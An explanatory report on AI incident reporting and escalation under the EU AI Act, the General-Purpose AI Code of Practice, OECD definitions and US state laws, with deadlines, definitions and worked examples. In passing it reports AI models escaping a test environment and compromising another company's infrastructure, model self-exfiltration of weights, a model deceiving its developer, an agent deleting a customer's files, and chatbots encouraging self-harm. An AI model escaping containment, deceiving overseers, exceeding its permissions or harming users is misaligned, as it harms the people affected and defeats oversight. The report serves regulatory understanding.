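# AI incident reporting and escalation: what laws and standards require

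## What counts as an AI incident, and what are reporting and escalation?

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, and sending the record to someone outside the organisation that built or runs the system who can act on it or learn from it. The recipient is usually a government authority, but may be a customer or a public database. Escalation happens earlier, inside the organisation, when whoever first notices the problem passes it to people with the authority to switch the system off, consult lawyers or notify a regulator.

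Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and drug makers have reported their accidents for decades, but AI incident reporting is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. California and New York have since passed laws on such reporting.

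In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the EU's AI Act made this event reportable but may not make future ones reportable. Whether an incident must be reported depends largely on what kind of text imposes the duty and how that text defines an incident.

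### Law, code and standard

A law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act opens with a typical requirement: providers of high-risk AI systems "shall report any serious incident". A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk systems are those used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, and those tied to regulated products.

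Developers of large models can choose to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how they can show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office even if they don't sign the code.

Voluntary standards are not legally binding on their own. A company may adopt all, some or none of the best-known American text in the field, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST cannot fine it for adopting none. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and of the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, a set of 29 criteria for describing an incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental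 body of mostly wealthy democracies. A standard becomes mandatory only when a statute or contract requires someone to follow it.

In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) distinguish laws, written by governments and multilateral organisations, from standards, written by standards bodies. In principle, a law can set a duty and leave the method to a standard. But Agarwal and Nene found no globally accepted standard that defines an AI incident or specifies how to record one.

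### Incident, hazard and near miss

Much later work starts from a definition that the OECD published in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
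- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The list is broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, financial loss counts as harm to property, and "use" includes deliberate misuse. An event can qualify even before the system's release, for instance if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

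The definition does, however, require that the harm has happened. The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to one of the four harms but has not, and Perset and Aranda count near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) as hazards. They define a serious AI incident as one that involves a death, serious harm to health, or a comparably grave version of the other harms, and an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They leave each jurisdiction to decide where "serious" begins.

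The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit public archive that opened in November 2020, defines an incident differently from the OECD. It had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The database's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors work from public sources and do not rule on every factual claim. The larger difference from the OECD's definition is the inclusion of "near harm". In the guide's example, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, and nobody is hurt. The database counts this as an incident, while the OECD counts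 it as a hazard.

Small changes to the story move it around:

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hits the worker, who needs hospital treatment | Incident, probably a serious one | Incident |
| The worker cuts the power in time | Hazard (a near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| The robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Hazard, arguably | Usually not an incident |
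| A researcher shows that stickers could confuse the robot's camera, but nobody has tried it on a real one | Hazard | "Issue", not an incident |

The third row follows from the guide's condition that near harm requires something independent of the system to have prevented the outcome. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not normally qualify. This makes some sense, because otherwise every emergency stop would produce a database entry. Oddly, though, two equally dangerous malfunctions can be classified differently if a built-in sensor prevented harm in one case and luck prevented it in the other. The fourth row follows the AI Incident Database's treatment of research showing that slightly altered street signs can fool machine-learning systems. The database classifies a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited as an "issue".

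The terms vary between these texts. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, as the database does, but use "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD, for a condition inside a system. Legislators have mostly avoided using "incident" on its own. The EU AI Act requires reporting of a "serious incident", which it defines with a four-part list of harms much like the OECD's. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act neither defines "incident" on its own nor requires anyone to report one. California and New York use "critical safety incident" for four narrow kinds of event involving the most advanced models. The robot that a worker stops in time would therefore count as an incident in a public archive, but the provider very likely would not have to report it under the EU Act.

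### From detection to corrective action

The Commission illustrates indirect harm with a company's recruitment software that rejects well-qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity. The employer then pursues only the applications that the software lets through.

An incident can be reported only after someone notices it. Developers of large models run automated classifiers on what users type and what the model answers, and slower checks on stored logs, but these miss a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Biased recruitment is hard for any monitor to detect because each rejection looks ordinary and the pattern only shows across many applications. Detection may well depend on a rejected applicant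 complaining.

The next step is triage, in which someone checks whether the complaint is a false alarm and, if it isn't, assigns the incident a severity level. That level determines who is told and how quickly. Companies set their own severity scales, and Sidhu and colleagues cite the lack of a standard classification as one reason triage may be hard to compare across companies.

Internal escalation then brings the matter to people with the authority to act. They may suspend the software and order staff to keep the logs. They must also work out whether any law requires a report, which the engineer who read the complaint probably cannot judge. If the complaint sits in a support queue for a month, every later stage starts a month late.

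Notification is the first report to an authority, and it often contains little detail. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that is short of time should send an incomplete initial report and complete it later. The Commission's draft template has fields for when the incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" might be the day the company fixed the software or the day the harm to applicants stopped.

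During the investigation, the company tries to establish what went wrong. An engineer will want to fix the software at once, but a fix can destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft mentions overwritten training data and modified log files as things to look out for. The company then submits a final report with the root cause, as far as the company has established it.

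Corrective action means retraining the software, withdrawing it, or perhaps going back to the rejected applicants. Most descriptions put it last, but a company may switch a system off within minutes of detecting an incident and call the regulator days later. The Act includes corrective action in the provider's duty to investigate.

### The five parts of a reporting duty

Anyone drafting an incident reporting law has to settle the same five questions. Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions and also covers voluntary schemes and the anonymity of reporters, but a shorter list is enough for comparing legal duties.

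| Part | What the law has to settle |
|---|---|
| Who must report | The company that built the system, the one that uses it, or both |
| What triggers the duty | Which events count, how grave they must be, and how closely the AI must be tied to the harm |
| When the clock starts | The event from which the deadline runs |
| Who receives the report | One authority or several, national or local |
| What must be documented afterwards | The investigation, the cause, the corrective action and the records to keep |

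The first question is harder to answer for AI than for most products because the relevant knowledge is split between organisations. In the recruitment example, the vendor understands the model while the employer (a "deployer" under the EU AI Act) sees the applicants, so neither may have enough information to recognise the incident alone.

A trigger specifies how the AI must be connected to the harm, as well as the harm itself. The Commission's draft treats an AI malfunction as the cause of a harm if the harm would not, or would probably not, have occurred in its concrete form without the malfunction. This includes cases where a physician relies on a faulty AI analysis of a scan and makes the wrong diagnosis. Triggers also differ on whether harm must already have occurred. Most of the EU's list covers harm that has occurred, while one of California's four categories covers a model that deceives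 its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no one has been hurt.

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. Under Article 73, the time runs from when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, rather than from when the incident occurs. This is fair to a provider that could not have known sooner, but it also gives more time to one that learns of incidents late because its monitoring is weak. It is also unclear whether the time starts when an engineer becomes aware or when the general counsel does, so the legal deadline depends directly on how well the company escalates incidents internally.

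A single company may have to report to several authorities. In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, while reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The documentation that follows the first notice is the least visible part of the duty, but any learning probably depends on it, because a notice written within days will rarely contain a reliable account of the cause.

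### Why governments want reports

The Commission's draft guidance lists early warning as the first purpose of reporting, since an authority that receives reports from many providers can spot a harmful pattern that no single provider would see. Reporting is also meant to hold providers accountable for how their systems behave and to let authorities step in quickly. The OECD puts more weight on learning. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article that introduces its definitions, argues that policymakers who know which incidents occur, and how often, can write better rules to prevent repeats. Learning across companies seems especially valuable for AI, because many products run on the same few models and a fault in one product is likely to turn up in others.

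Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and report that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two aims require conflicting designs. People describe their mistakes more freely when they will not be fined. American aviation deals with this partly by running separate channels. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary programmes, each for a different group such as pilots, dispatchers or technicians. Coverage can be very high, and one study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the agency's reporting systems.

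Nobody can give a comparable figure for AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a tracker that finds cases in news coverage and uses language models to classify them, so events that no journalist covers do not appear. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that rising totals in such sources may reflect more press attention or more use of AI rather than more dangerous systems. Entries also differ in how many cases they cover. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. For 2025 they found 12 full matches, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a few entries each covered very many cases.

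Mandatory reports ought to be better evidence than press clippings, but it is less certain that other companies will learn from them. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different parts of the regulatory system, and that no one has a mandate to consolidate them or share them publicly.

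## What must providers of high-risk AI systems report under the EU AI Act?

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days. This duty formally began on 2 August 2026, but it probably binds nobody before 2 December 2027 because EU legislators postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They did so in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

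### Which systems and which harms

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are products that EU safety law already covers, or safety components of such products (Annex I). AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example.

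A provider can also decide that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document that assessment before putting the system on the market, and an authority can override it. Until an authority does, the provider does not have to report incidents under Article 73.

The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which the July 2026 changes left alone, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

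- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Whether an incident must be reported often depends on whether it is "serious", a word the Act does not define. The European Commission proposed some thresholds in its draft guidance of September 2025. Serious harm to health would include a condition that puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay, and a psychological illness that stops a person from functioning day to day. Damage to property would count if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious. A blackout that engineers fix in two days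 would presumably not qualify, but the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct would, as would the destruction of a substation that takes years to replace.

Only (c) has no severity threshold in the Act. Read literally, it would require a report whenever a system led to any breach of, say, EU anti-discrimination law. The Commission's draft narrows it to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. That worry is reasonable, but the Commission added the words "on a large scale" itself, and a court might not accept them. The draft also isn't entirely consistent. One of its examples of indirect harm is a lender that refuses a single person a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. The Commission used the example to illustrate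 causation, not scale, but a provider deciding whether to report an individual case could cite the draft for either answer.

### When the report is due

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where that was, the Commission's draft points it to the deployer's place of business. The EU AI Act sets these limits:

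| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident (general rule) | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms interests people share, such as public health or the functioning of democratic institutions, across several countries. It must either reach people in at least two member states besides the one where it started or where the company responsible is based, or be committed by the same company in at least three member states at once. Article 73(3) appears to make a widespread infringement a trigger in its own right, but in its draft the Commission reads the paragraph more narrowly, requiring the infringement to be a serious incident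 as well.

These deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If it finds the link on day three, it must report then, and it must report by day 15 even if it is still investigating. After a death the threshold is lower, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

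The Act is less clear about whose awareness starts the time limits. They run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This could mean that a software maker's time limit starts when a hospital using the software learns of an incident, even if the hospital has told nobody. It could also mean that the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer has to make the report itself because it cannot reach the provider. The narrower reading seems more sensible, since a company cannot report an incident it does not know about. The Commission's draft mostly refers to the provider's awareness alone, but its passage on infrastructure says "provider/deployer".

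The draft also has no test for when a company as a whole becomes aware. Until the Commission or a court settles this, it is safest to count from when the complaint first reached an employee who could have understood what it described.

The option of sending an incomplete first report matters most for infrastructure, because two days will rarely be enough to tell whether damage is irreversible. Under the Commission's draft, providers should send an initial report whenever they don't yet know. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report.

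### After the first report

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority, which under the draft means responding within 24 hours.

The Act prohibits providers from altering the system before informing the authorities only when the change is part of an investigation. The Commission's draft extends this rule to software updates, configuration changes and replacement hardware. In either case, the provider has to inform the authority but doesn't need its permission. A company that finds a dangerous fault can therefore send the notice and install the fix within the hour. Neither text explicitly requires the company to keep a copy of the old version for investigators, but doing so seems prudent.

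The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's general market surveillance law. For a product that presents a serious risk, these can include withdrawal, recall or a sales ban. Because the first report may be incomplete and the provider may not yet know the cause, measures taken this early will probably be precautionary. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that enforce them.

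### Where other laws take over

Paragraphs 9 and 10 of Article 73 cut the duty down for providers that already report under other EU laws.

If a provider of an Annex III system has equivalent reporting duties under other laws, paragraph 9 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this to critical infrastructure and much of finance, and gives examples of breaches that providers would still have to report. One is a system that decides where to cut power during shortages and relies on a proxy for household income, so that poor areas lose supply first. Another is a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

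The draft seems inconsistent about critical infrastructure. The Act sets a two-day limit for reporting disruptions of critical infrastructure, yet the draft concludes that for AI in electricity, gas, water or road traffic, only rights breaches are reportable under the Act. Elsewhere, the draft says a provider should treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident if it learns that a utility has reported the disruption as severe under EU cybersecurity law and that the provider's AI caused it. The passages are consistent if paragraph 9 depends on who the provider is. A utility that built its own system already reports disruptions under the other law and may leave them out of its reports under the Act. A software company that sells to utilities may have no such duty, and would then have two days to report them under the Act. The wording of paragraph 9 supports this reading because it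 refers to *providers* that are subject to equivalent duties, but the Commission did not draw the distinction clearly.

Paragraph 10 sets the same limit for AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. Under the Act, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights, to an authority that each member state chooses for the purpose. Deaths and injuries are reported through the reporting system for medical devices instead.

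AI in cars, aircraft and ships is outside Article 73 altogether, because the Act leaves those products almost entirely to their own safety laws.

### Monitoring, logs and fines

Because a provider can only report what it knows about, Article 72 requires it to run a post-market monitoring system. The provider must collect and review experience from the AI system's use to identify any need for corrective action. It must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the AI system's technical documentation. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan, instead of the binding template originally intended. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

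Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating internal escalation, and it leaves providers to design those procedures.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system in use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A small employer could unexpectedly take on these duties if the vendor of its recruitment software has gone out of business.

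The evidence for these reports is in the system's logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is ample for a sudden failure but may not be enough for a biased hiring tool, because the pattern may emerge only after a year of rejections, when the earliest logs may already have been deleted.

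Article 99(4) lists the provisions whose breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list omits the reporting duty in Article 73, but it includes the provider's general duties, such as having a quality management system, and the deployer's duties under Article 26. A provider with no reporting procedure is therefore more clearly exposed to that fine than one that has a procedure and ignores it. Member states must still set penalties for every infringement of the Act, so a missed report can be punished, but the amount depends on national law. For systems under the AI Office, the Omnibus lets the Office impose fines on the Article 99(4) scale for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)".

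### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template for providers on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. In its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), it asked in particular for examples of how the Article 73 reporting duty interacts with other reporting regimes.

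The Commission's draft is most useful on indirect causation, because an AI system often does harm through a person who acts on its output. The Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred without the malfunction. It also limits the provider's responsibility to reporting harm that arises from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, which excludes harm due to wrong and unexpected use. Whether the provider must report an incident can therefore depend on how well it ought to have known its users.

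The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to design a compliance procedure. The Commission's draft clarifies some of them, such as harm to health and property, but does not define awareness. Several passages are also unfinished. For example, the draft has only an ellipsis in place of an example of the medical device exception, and its criteria for when a deployer "cannot reach" a provider stop after the 24-hour rule. Other critics object that the draft overlooks incidents involving several AI agents, though this concerns the scope of the reporting duty more than its clarity.

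The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, had expected one to apply from 2 August 2026. In a later notice, which appears in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised the guidance during 2026. In August Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft. The draft is not binding, and the Omnibus has already made parts of it out of date. For example, the draft lists machinery among the products subject to Article 73, but machinery is no longer subject to that article.

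### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, which mainly delayed the high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start. The classification rules and the main duties on providers and deployers now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

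Machinery has joined the products that the Act leaves to their own safety laws. The Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An injury to a worker caused by a factory robot may therefore become reportable under the machinery rules instead of the Act.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), the provider of a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Office's exclusive remit covers two groups of systems:

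- systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company, or another company in its group, developed
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as EU law designates them

National authorities remain responsible for some AI systems built on a provider's own models. These exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

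An AI company that sells recruitment software running on its own language model will report a serious incident to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds the same software on that company's model will report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. The deadlines are the same. After receiving a report, the AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. For a large American company, that may well be Ireland, even if the rejected applicants live in Portugal. The Omnibus does not require the Office to inform the Portuguese authority in the same way, though the general duties of cooperation may lead it to.

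The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces the Commission's answers to member states on the original proposal. In them, the Commission said it expected to need 53 more full-time staff for its wider role and estimated that national authorities would together have needed 117 for the same work.

### Does anyone have to report yet?

Sources disagree on when Article 73 takes effect. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives 2 August 2026 for both monitoring and incident reporting in *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

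Digital Policy Alert is right on the letter of the law. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date and then lists exceptions. The Omnibus exception covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules in Article 6 and the duties on logging, quality management and deployers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and no exception covers it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also notes that the deferral is limited to Chapter III, though the firm was mainly concerned with transparency duties.

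But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and only Article 6 makes a system high-risk. Even Annex III lists systems as high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(2)". Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 binds nobody. The Commission made the same argument to member states in December 2025, explaining that duties outside the postponed sections might already apply but would "not yet have practical effect". It was discussing the proposed Omnibus, and its example was Article 86, on the right to an explanation of a decision. The final Omnibus postpones the same sections, so the same reasoning applies to Article 73 under the final law.

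Article 111(2), also amended in July, covers high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply. The Act applies to their providers and deployers only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. For Annex III systems the date is 2 December 2027, so those on sale today will stay outside the high-risk regime, including Article 73, unless they are significantly redesigned after it.

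So Article 73 has very probably had no practical effect since August 2026, even though it formally applies. A court could disagree, but it would have to find a meaning for "high-risk" that does not depend on Article 6.

The rule on older systems may matter more than the delay. Under the Omnibus recitals, one unit sold before the start date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays unchanged. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could still be selling the same product in 2032 with no duty to report incidents. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even for older systems. AI products tend to change often, so perhaps few will keep the exemption for long, but it gives vendors a reason to describe each update as minor.

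### A death in a hospital

Suppose a company launches an emergency triage tool in January 2028. The tool uses a patient's symptoms and vital signs to rate how urgently they need a doctor. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, so the postponed rules apply by then. Suppose also, for now, that the tool is not legally a medical device, and that a national authority supervises it because the company built it on another firm's model.

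| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March | The tool rates a man with chest pain as low risk. A clinician accepts the rating and sees other patients first. The man dies. | The hospital and the company must keep the logs they control until at least 7 September. |
| Monday 13 March | The hospital reviews the death and finds the rating. | The hospital must immediately inform the company, then the importer or distributor and the authority (within 24 hours, under the draft). |
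| Tuesday 14 March | The hospital tells the company. | The company's 10-day limit starts. |
| Thursday 16 March | The company's engineers study the logs and suspect that the rating contributed. | The company must report immediately, even if the report is incomplete. |
| Thursday 23 March | The authority has had the report for seven days. | The authority must have taken appropriate measures. |
| Friday 24 March | Ten days have passed since the company became aware. | The company must have reported by now, even with the cause unknown. |

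The table assumes that the company first suspected a link on 16 March. An authority might well argue that anyone reading the hospital's message would have suspected one on the 14th. If the clock starts when the hospital became aware, the outer limit also moves a day earlier, to 23 March. If the man had survived with permanent brain damage, the company would have had until 29 March, and a reasonable likelihood of a link, rather than a suspicion, would have required it to report sooner.

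The case can still fall under Article 73 even though a clinician made the final decision. The Commission's draft includes a nearly identical example, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The company could still dispute the link between the system and the death, perhaps by showing that the man would have died at the same hour even with prompt treatment, or that a nurse had entered another patient's readings. It would struggle to argue that a busy clinician's trust in the rating was unexpected, since the product is meant to be relied on in those conditions.

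This conclusion depends on the assumption that the tool is not a medical device. Software that assesses a patient's condition to guide treatment will usually be one under EU law. In that case paragraph 10 applies, and the company reports the death under the medical device rules, not Article 73. It would have to file an Article 73 report only if the incident also involved a breach of fundamental rights, for example if the investigation found that the tool routinely underrated chest pain in women. Under the Commission's draft, the breach would also have to occur on a large scale.

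## What must developers of the most capable general-purpose models report in the EU?

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to track serious incidents, keep records of them and of possible ways to correct them, and report the relevant facts "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

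Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, list what a report must contain or explain when a national authority should also receive one. Most of the detail on reporting is in Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, call Commitment 9 "the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting".

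### Which models the duty covers

The duty covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's (2025) July guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

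The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to address this, for example by updating the threshold. Otherwise, companies well behind the frontier could face reporting rules designed for a handful of laboratories. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to be exempted from some reporting commitments.

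Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have a longer transition. Their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### How signatories find incidents

The European Commission (2025) published the final Code in July 2025. Commitment 9 has four measures, and the first concerns detecting incidents. Signatories agree to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report incidents to the signatory or to the AI Office. Developers often need this outside information because they may see only the text passing through their servers, not what a customer's product does with it.

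The Code is less strict about how signatories watch for incidents themselves. They need only "consider" the example methods in the Code's Measure 3.5. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one of these methods, checking places such as public forums, social media and code repositories for patterns in how people use a model. A company could apparently consider this method and decide against it, though it must still monitor its models in some way after release.

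Signatories should also keep records before anything goes wrong because, according to the Code's recitals, relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident. Commitment 9 does not specify which logs to keep. For AI agents, which carry out many steps with little supervision, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, which tools it uses and which tasks it delegates. Without those records, a company might know that an agent deleted a customer's files but not which earlier instruction led to the deletion.

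Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but they include data on them in a serious incident report if the two seem connected. Hennis points out that a company may also have to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office describing a model's risks, because of near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about near misses eventually, but there is no fixed deadline.

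### When the first report is due

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report according to the harm. Most of its limits match those in Article 73:

| What the model's involvement led to | Limit under the Code | Limit under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate limit |
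| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

Unlike Article 73, the Code starts the reporting period when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, not when it becomes aware of the incident itself. If a company read about a cyberattack in March and discovered from its logs in May that the attackers had used its model, its five days would start in May.

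However, involvement is easier to establish than causation. The reporting period starts once the company knows that the attackers used its model, even if it can't yet tell whether they would have succeeded without it. The Code also covers cases where a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. It doesn't specify whether such a suspicion counts as awareness and starts the reporting period, so a cautious company would assume that it does.

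The limits allow for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. They are also maximums, since Commitment 9 repeats the Act's words "without undue delay". A company that understands on the first day how its model contributed to a death should probably not wait until the tenth day to report it.

The Code gives little guidance on when an incident is serious. Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting among the questions it leaves unanswered. The European Commission suggests thresholds in its draft guidance on Article 73, but states that the guidance does not cover the duty under Article 55. Guidance is most lacking for breaches of fundamental rights, for which the Code adds no severity threshold to the Act's definition. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to many small breaches of data protection law. The Code reduces the paperwork somewhat by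 letting signatories combine similar incidents from the same reporting period, as long as they meet the deadline for the first one.

### What the reports contain

The initial report covers seven points:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do in response
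- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

If the company does not yet know something, it says so in the report. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

Companies rarely recommend what their own regulator should do, but this recommendation may carry some weight because the Act does not prescribe how the AI Office should respond to incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act explicitly gives authorities the task of responding to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but leaves the response to incidents involving models to the Commission's discretion.

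The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company therefore largely decides when the 60 days begin, and the Code does not limit how long an incident may stay unresolved. The Code is still stricter than Article 73, which requires no regular updates and sets no deadline for a complete report.

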